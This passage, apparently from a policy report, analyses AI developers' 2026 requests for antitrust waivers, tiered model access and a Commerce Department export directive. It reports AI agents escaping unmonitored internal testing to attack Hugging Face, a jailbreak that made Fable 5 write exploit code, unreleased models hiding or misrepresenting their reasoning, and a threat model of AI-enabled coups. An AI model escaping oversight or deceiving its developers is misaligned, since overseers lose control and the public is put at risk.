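SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the moat argument, just as it weakened OpenAI's objection in 2025. The law would not cover the entrant in the earlier hypothetical example, which had revenue of $100 million and faced a fixed cost of $50 million. Among the companies it covers, that cost would be heaviest for one just over the $500 million threshold, at 10 percent of revenue, compared with 0.5 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The rule could therefore slow a mid-sized challenger, but it would affect a start-up only if California lowered the threshold or if investors worried about costs years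 ahead.

OpenAI had also largely decided to do what it was asking for. Five days after the request, it said it now required monitoring for all training and testing of its most capable models when they use tools. Once a company has paid for a safeguard, it gains if its rivals must pay too. But the request closely matched what had gone wrong, since the July agents escaped during internal testing that nobody was adequately monitoring. That makes it one of the better requests made after such incidents by Birkland's standard that policy should address the proximate cause of a failure.

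OpenAI risked little by asking California to strengthen SB 53, however, because the legislature had only ten days left to pass bills that year. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company supported a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*). As then drafted, that framework would have replaced state laws on how companies build AI models, including SB 53, for three years. OpenAI was therefore backing a plan to override the law it had asked California to strengthen. It was not trying to escape regulation altogether, since the federal rules would have included incident reports and outside audits.

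### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The request that drew the most attention came from Anthropic, which had not caused the Hugging Face incident. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to make AI more capable at a slower rate. He argued that this was needed because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

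Amodei accepted that the incident had hurt nobody and had done little economic damage. He was worried about a more capable group of agents behaving just as badly. He wrote that within six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that every frontier developer should therefore act as if the incident had happened to it.

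He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once and wanted governments to require it of other developers. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

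The second step contained the request for an exemption. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he wrote that this support could take the form of "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The most specific wording, quoted by The Indian Express, is that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

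Amodei had called for regulation, and Anthropic had discussed a slowdown, before the incident. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review. Amodei responded with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, the Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned on 29 June, before the attack, that antitrust law might prevent one.

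This fits Kingdon's description of a prepared solution waiting for a problem. It shows that Anthropic didn't invent its fears in September to fit the news. It also shows that the incident didn't convince the company that a pause might be needed, although Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for acting now.

### The case for slowing down together

Amodei's safety argument depends on what developers would do with the extra time. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or mount an attack, so researchers could not have learned much from them. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believed that studying it for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

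A company that believes this would still need its rivals' agreement, because it would earn less by slowing down alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each earn $5 billion if both race ahead and $7 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns $2 billion and the other earns $9 billion. Each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so without an agreement both race and earn $5 billion each instead of $7 billion.

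A price-fixing cartel has the same structure, except for where the additional $2 billion comes from. The public also gains if the money comes from avoiding accidents, but loses if it comes from customers who pay more or wait longer for better products. A company would be equally eager for the agreement in both cases, so we can't tell from its eagerness which one applies.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is an honest description of what coordination is for if a developer is worried about being overtaken, but it is also what a critic would expect the leading company to want.

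### Why an agreement might break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, which courts use for most other agreements, a judge examines the market and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The choice of rule often decides the case, because a defendant under the per se rule cannot argue that the agreement had benefits.

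A promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction of output under antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that companies that promise one another to slow down run a much higher antitrust risk than companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable.

A good safety argument may not justify restricting competition, even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because judges weigh an agreement's effect on competition and may not decide that competition itself is bad for the public. The Court said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Developers who argue that competition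 makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

Not all of the cooperation under discussion carries this risk, as the following rough ranking shows.

| What the companies would do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share warnings about cyberattacks | Low, since the authorities have said that antitrust law allows it |
| Carry out joint safety research | Fairly low, and courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
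| Agree on tests a model must pass before release | Uncertain, and dependent on whether the tests delay products or exclude rivals |
| Limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to build better AI | High, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge such projects under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, and it limits partners' liability to actual rather than triple damages if they notify the government. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a slowdown agreement would.

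### Did the companies need a waiver?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. But the next day he wrote that OpenAI did not believe it needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting. Lehane then said that OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

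The two chief executives were partly talking about different things. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a general agreement to slow down. If so, they belong near the top of the table, where the risk is low. A joint limit on training belongs at the bottom, and Altman's statement does not make one lawful.

Amodei's most specific wording asks for an antitrust waiver for "conversations", the part of coordination that needs one least. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Indian Express reports that antitrust experts also criticised the proposal, arguing that existing doctrines would already allow coordination to prevent a catastrophe. That view is reasonable for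 exchanges of information, but the engineers' case makes it look optimistic for an actual slowdown.

Legal uncertainty can do harm even where the companies would eventually win. Eight months before the incident, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter clearly beneficial cooperation. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust authorities had withdrawn their general guidance on cooperation between competitors. An article in Lawfare proposed that they reinstate and update it, and confirm that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

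However, such guidance only states what the authorities intend. It doesn't stop private parties from suing, as they could after the pandemic letters of 2020. For a real slowdown, the companies would need Congress to pass a law that either let them agree on a limit or set the limit itself. If Congress set the limit, the companies wouldn't need an agreement, and the decision would rest with legislators rather than with companies that sell AI.

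### Moats, cartels and bootleggers

Three days after the essay appeared, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

Regulation that keeps newcomers out and a waiver that lets established companies coordinate are more worrying together than either is alone. Cartels tend to fail because newcomers undercut them, and the regulation would prevent that. By October the administration had adopted this criticism. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption is much broader than a waiver for conversations,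 which matters for judging whether the companies asked for more than safety required.

Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to who would make the rules. He wrote in an essay that if AI is as important as its makers claim, its rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", and he called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Gomez competes with these companies and would suffer from a rule that favoured them, but his objection about who decides would hold whoever made it.

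Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applied two of the economic theories described earlier. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators costs it money, and becomes a competitive advantage only if governments impose the same cost on its rivals, as Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs would predict. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic is both the preacher and the bootlegger. The newspaper also complained that Amodei had not explained how he arrived at his forecast of six to twelve months. This criticism seems fair to me, because the urgency of the request depends on how capable agents will be a year later. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but weak evidence of their future capability.

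Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, and noted that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters. A leading company gains more than its competitors from any arrangement that keeps them all in their current positions. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* acknowledged that Amodei might well have benevolent intentions, but predicted that costly rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

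Amodei has responded to accusations of regulatory capture in general terms. In a post preserved by The Code/X Archive, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models and let developers who are catching up continue.

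If the rules took that form, most of the cartel argument would fail, because companies that are behind would be free to catch up. The rules would also be hard to reconcile with the promise that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. The most likely interpretation is that the leaders would keep their positions relative to one another but lose ground to everyone else. It is doubtful that they would accept this for long. A law would have to specify the arrangement, since a waiver that only allowed the leaders to talk to one another would not do so.

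Two other critics questioned the motives behind the proposal more than how it would work. David Sacks, an investor who often criticises Amodei, said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) was to agree not to build it, and that demanding regulation in return would look like "blackmail". OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can stop on its own for at least a few weeks, but not that it could stop for the year or two Amodei had in mind while its rivals continued. Just before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had suggested that AI companies emphasised security problems because they planned to sell security products. Huang had a commercial interest of his own, because a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

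### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and sought triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

The consumers relied on executives' public statements and had no leaked documents or inside witnesses. They said the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' favourable replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks was the confirmation. They also treated the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown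 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

In their suit, the consumers did not allege that the safety concerns were fake, and under the per se rule they wouldn't need to.

The consumers face two serious obstacles. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one designed to hurt competitors, so asking for the waiver cannot itself have been illegal. That case concerned a campaign by railways against trucking companies, the rivalry Stigler studied. The consumers must also show an actual agreement, and several chief executives can praise the same idea in public without having made one. OpenAI's pause is poor evidence of an agreement, since the company had an obvious reason of its own to pause and acted before Amodei wrote.

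Even if the suit fails, it gives some support to Amodei's claim that the legal risk is real. It also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to advise against publicly discussing safety with competitors. If developers followed that advice, outsiders would find it harder to monitor any coordination on safety.

### What the companies had obtained by December 2026

By early December neither Congress nor the antitrust authorities had granted a waiver. The closest thing to one was a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September that legislators had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill in late November, and members hoped to pass it by the end of the year,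 according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The most important limit on the Banks-Schiff proposal is that it covers information sharing and would not permit an agreement to slow down. Most of the proposal fits the July incident, in which an early warning from one developer might have helped the others. The part about Chinese companies doesn't fit, because no Chinese company was involved, and AI developers have a commercial interest in protecting their products from copying. That part also has a safety rationale, since whoever copies a model may remove its safeguards, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't support it.

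The federal framework that OpenAI supported had also changed. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, identifies the three-year override of state laws as the provision that drew the most opposition. The incident did not prompt the override, which was already in the first draft of 4 June. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. If that version passes, developers will get new duties without the override that originally accompanied them.

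Amodei also changed his emphasis. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation, none of which is an antitrust waiver: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. The White House had meanwhile issued an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to using embedded evaluators across the industry. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but their plans for AI were still unclear on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

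The safety improvements that followed the incident didn't require exclusive access or exemptions from rules. OpenAI extended its monitoring, isolated its test environments more strictly and rewrote its rules on who can stop a test. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators. Each company acted on its own and at its own expense. These changes don't amount to the slowdown Amodei wanted, but they address most of what went wrong in July.

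### Exemptions sought without an incident

AI companies asked for relief from rules long before any agent attacked anyone. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to shield developers from the growing number of state AI laws and to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It presented both as necessary to stay ahead of China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the ban objected to a patchwork of rules, as Toys "R" Us had in 2007. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July.

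Birhane and colleagues (2026) found that the most common justifications of this kind were innovation, red tape and national interest. None of these depends on a safety incident, and each is more persuasive without one, since it is easier to call a rule red tape when nothing has gone wrong.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorted what witnesses and senators said in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI into recurring themes. One is "AI nationalism", which includes the belief that AI embodies American values and that the country is in a hostile race with others. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked for "precision regulation" that would govern particular uses of AI but not the technology itself, so as not to hinder innovation. Industry witnesses introduced the link between unrestricted development and American values, and some senators then adopted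 it.

The hearings support the idea that industry arguments can shape how legislators see an issue even without a crisis, but they don't show that the arguments changed any votes. The 99 to 1 defeat of the ban suggests that such arguments have limited influence, at least once an exemption is conspicuous enough for senators to vote on it separately.

After an incident, a company that had called the danger speculative and warned that rules would make the country lose its lead can argue instead that the danger is too great to leave to competition. Both arguments appeal to the national interest. OpenAI promised that lighter rules would preserve America's lead, and Amodei later promised the same of pacing. The change of argument may simply reflect new evidence, and the July attack was new evidence by any standard. But OpenAI also stopped mentioning the cost of compliance. In 2025 it warned California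 about the effect on small developers, and when it asked for stricter duties in 2026, it had already begun paying to meet them itself.

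## Who gets access when an AI model is judged too dangerous to release?

Most of what AI companies asked for in 2025 and 2026 required action by a legislature or regulator, but they can withhold a model without anyone's permission. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous can usually keep using it, which gives the developer exclusive access to the model's capabilities, whether it acted out of fear, greed or both. Under tiered access, the developer releases a model, or its strongest version, only to selected users or in stages, and the users who have access share the developer's advantage over everyone else.

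The ability that makes a model dangerous often makes it commercially valuable too. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, attackers could use it to break into computers, and a software company could use it to fix its products before its competitors fix theirs. So access to such a model is often more valuable when the safety reason for withholding it is stronger.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

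In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version of it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who expected that people could use such technology for disinformation or propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI called its approach "staged release" and "partnership-based model sharing". It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy. GPT-2 had few commercial uses, so the delay gave nobody much of an advantage.

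Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed to act first. It therefore gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

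The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The main criterion was how many people depend on an organisation's systems. This is a sensible way to prevent harm, because fixing a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update, including firms outside the programme.

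But the same criterion favours large companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and a customer might well prefer them to a smaller competitor without access to the best model. Google competes with Anthropic in AI, so Anthropic was not simply keeping the model from its rivals.

By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is a substantial gain for defenders, but the figure counts flaws found rather than repaired, and doesn't show how many a publicly available model would have found. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, subject to its security requirements. RUSI describes the wider access as partly an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Some people had dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt.

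According to TechYes, OpenAI also created a vetted tier for security work, limiting a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected users. Its earlier schemes had admitted vetted professionals and institutions. Some researchers in such programmes complained that they did not understand what kind of access they had or how freely they could test a model.

On 9 June Anthropic tried a narrower restriction by releasing the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI similarly planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

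Splitting a model this way is closer to the narrowest measure that addresses the danger, because users such as novelists and accountants lose nothing. As with samples of thalidomide, safety can justify vetting who gets the stronger version, but not capping the number of users.

### A first look for the government

On 2 June 2026, a week before that release, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government priority access to AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

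Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners". They would work with the government to choose those partners. According to TechTarget, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. TechTarget called the final arrangement "voluntary on paper" because companies with government contracts might feel obliged to take part.

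The order gave two safety reasons for early access: officials need to know what a model can do before attackers have it, and the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities can use early access to repair their systems. Both are plausible after Glasswing. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws is as useful for that as for defence. The order requires developers and the government to agree on confidentiality and limits on use, but the public can't see the threshold or check how officials use the models.

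The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to "suspend all access" to both models "by any foreign national". The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic would need a licence to give any of them access, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

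Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had described the problem only verbally. The officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic, so it was not an obvious candidate for trying to raise a rival's costs. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

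Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government published no evidence against the findings. If the findings are right, attackers could get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 was recalled.

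Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the directive before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the directive, because the law did not require them to.

### Was using the model an export?

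The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials often use such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter unprecedented in its breadth.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the legal case. First, the regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his letter applied to foreigners from every country. Second, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can legally be an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's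 weights, the numbers that make it work.

The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology indirectly. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But under American rules, giving a foreigner the finished form of a program does not count as a release, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct some of the original code from it. The same reasoning suggests that giving a foreigner access to a model is not a release either. A user sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the restrictions a week later, before any court had ruled.

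### How access returned

The government returned the models in stages, and meanwhile it also limited a new model from OpenAI. The table shows how quickly access changed.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable), selected partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department sent its directive | No customers |
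| 26 June | Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5 | US organisations on a government list |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview | About 20 companies that the government had approved |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the remaining controls | Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July |
| Early July | The administration lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI could release it broadly |

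In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) noted that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

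OpenAI complied but objected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders, and should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 did not reach the company's own "critical" level of cyber danger. When the limits ended, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that officials had to approve the customer list.

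### Did the government exploit the jailbreak?

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators, and significant computing power for testing and research.

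The filter deals with the jailbreak, and early testing would help officials catch the next one. The promises built on nearly two years of cooperation. But a company negotiates from a weak position when the government has switched off its best product. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order, which made it difficult to call the order purely voluntary.

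Some people suspected the government of holding a grudge, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against that explanation, since OpenAI had no such dispute with the government. The directive was probably broader than the danger required, given what weaker models could do and how many harmless users it cut off. It is much less certain whether officials wanted the concessions from the beginning or overreacted to Amazon's report.

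Members of Congress from both parties objected to how the department had acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the department's policies before paying for more enforcement.

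### An unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

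Open models appear to fall outside the framework. That could help smaller developers, who would avoid a 30-day review, but some of them fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Both effects are plausible. The second would be strongest among buyers such as banks, which have to justify their choice of supplier to auditors and may value an official review even if it examined only cyberattacks and found nothing.

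Investors wanted more predictability too. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. That criticism seems stronger than the complaints about market share. Keeping the tests secret can stop developers from preparing for them, but that reason doesn't explain why officials also withheld the list of partners.

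### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI accepts that there is a good case for graded release. A developer can vet experts before giving them a version with fewer safeguards, control the setting in which they use it, and watch for harm before admitting more people. A developer that publishes the full model at once cannot take it back if something goes wrong. RUSI objects to the way companies and governments have treated the question of who gets access as a matter of national security.

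The first result, in its view, is fragmentation. Each company sets its own tiers of access, and people who are excluded have no published criteria and no way to appeal. Governments add their own rules. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but its powers are set out in a public law, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold.

RUSI also expects exclusion to push other countries towards their own models or Chinese ones. The June directive showed that allies could lose a model overnight. American restrictions may speed up such projects, but some had already begun. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that RUSI cites, dates from February 2026, two months before Glasswing.

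RUSI uses "capture" to mean nearly the reverse of what Stigler described. Without a common standard, each developer bargains with the government alone, so the government can shape what the developer sells. A company that officials have just called a security risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Being a trusted partner may also help a company win government contracts and keep rivals out. The events of June support the first part of this argument better than the second, since OpenAI and Anthropic both lost sales that month and neither gained a visible privilege over the other.

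### Keeping the strongest models inside

Developers can also limit access to their own staff. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, running agents and generating data. The company had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It gave a routine explanation, that it trains many experimental versions it never intends to sell.

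*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to control them in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. By November, staff were debating whether to make it a policy, for safety reasons, to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

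Restricting a model to internal use would prevent criminals from buying access to it, but the model itself could still misbehave. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because the agents responsible included an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally. A model used inside a developer may also have access to valuable code and computing power that no customer would give it.

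A company that kept a model internal would also lose less money than it appears. It would give up sales, but it could still use the model to design products and build the next model. One proposal, also reported in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, would sell outsiders the results through limited products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then depend on the developer for something they couldn't inspect or get elsewhere.

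Some employees told Axios they feared executives would put profit over safety by releasing models too early. If internal use proves profitable, the same motive could lead executives to withhold a model for longer than safety requires. Stopping training, by contrast, gives nobody exclusive access to a new model. A developer that argues for internal use therefore has to explain why the model is too dangerous for vetted outsiders but safe enough for its own staff to use every day.

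### From exclusive access to illegitimate power

The most serious objection to such arrangements is that they could concentrate political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Replacing these people with AI systems would remove that obstacle.

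One danger they describe is that a head of state could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Another is that a developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into systems that an army later uses. A third is exclusive access, where a few people inside a company or government have AI far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, while their opponents have nothing comparable. Those few people could use it to gain power gradually until they were able to take control.

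A safety incident could contribute to this even if no one is planning a coup. It would give the developer or the government a respectable reason to withhold the strongest models, and it might also justify letting fewer employees see them. According to Nolan, the August framework would limit the access of the developer's own staff to a model during the government's review. Limiting access makes theft less likely but leaves fewer people who could notice and report misuse.

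The argument first assumes that the gap in capability becomes very large. Mills reports that internal models had made advances that shocked researchers, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used one such model, a version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But the models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, and at least two companies had them.

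The second assumption is that others will not catch up in time. Copying GPT-2 took about six months. In June 2026, Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, but the report involved only routine work that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block as a precaution, so it provides little evidence of how close Kimi came to Mythos 5 at full strength. RUSI writes that some open models are catching up with the leading models in cybersecurity tests, though closed models are still better at the most difficult kinds of attack.

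A lag measured in months can also be misleading if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading developer and its rivals each improve by 10 points a month, and the rivals are six months, or 60 points, behind. The leader then uses an unreleased model to double its pace. After a year the gap is 60 + 12 × (20 − 10) = 180 points, and rivals at the old pace would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader had released the model and everyone's pace had doubled, the gap would still be 60 points, and the rivals could reach the leader's current level in three months.

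The speed at which open models have caught up in the past is weak evidence that they would catch up as quickly with a model that a company keeps to itself. Rivals caught up with earlier models partly because they could use them, study them and, in some cases, distil them, and they can't do any of this with a withheld model. Theft, staff changing employers and independent discovery would still narrow the gap, but nobody knows how fast.

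The argument also assumes that whoever holds the model can control it. The employees' main complaint was that they could not reliably control their strongest models. A model that deceives its developers would be hard to use in a coup, though it would be dangerous in other ways. Progress in controlling AI would make it easier to misuse a model for a coup unless someone also oversees the people who give the orders.

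Finally, the plotters have to keep their plans secret and withstand the state. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios about what was happening inside two companies, so secrecy was far from complete in 2026. A single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models the same evening. A government is therefore more likely to hold dangerous exclusive access than a company acting against it, because the government already commands an army and can order a company to deny others access.

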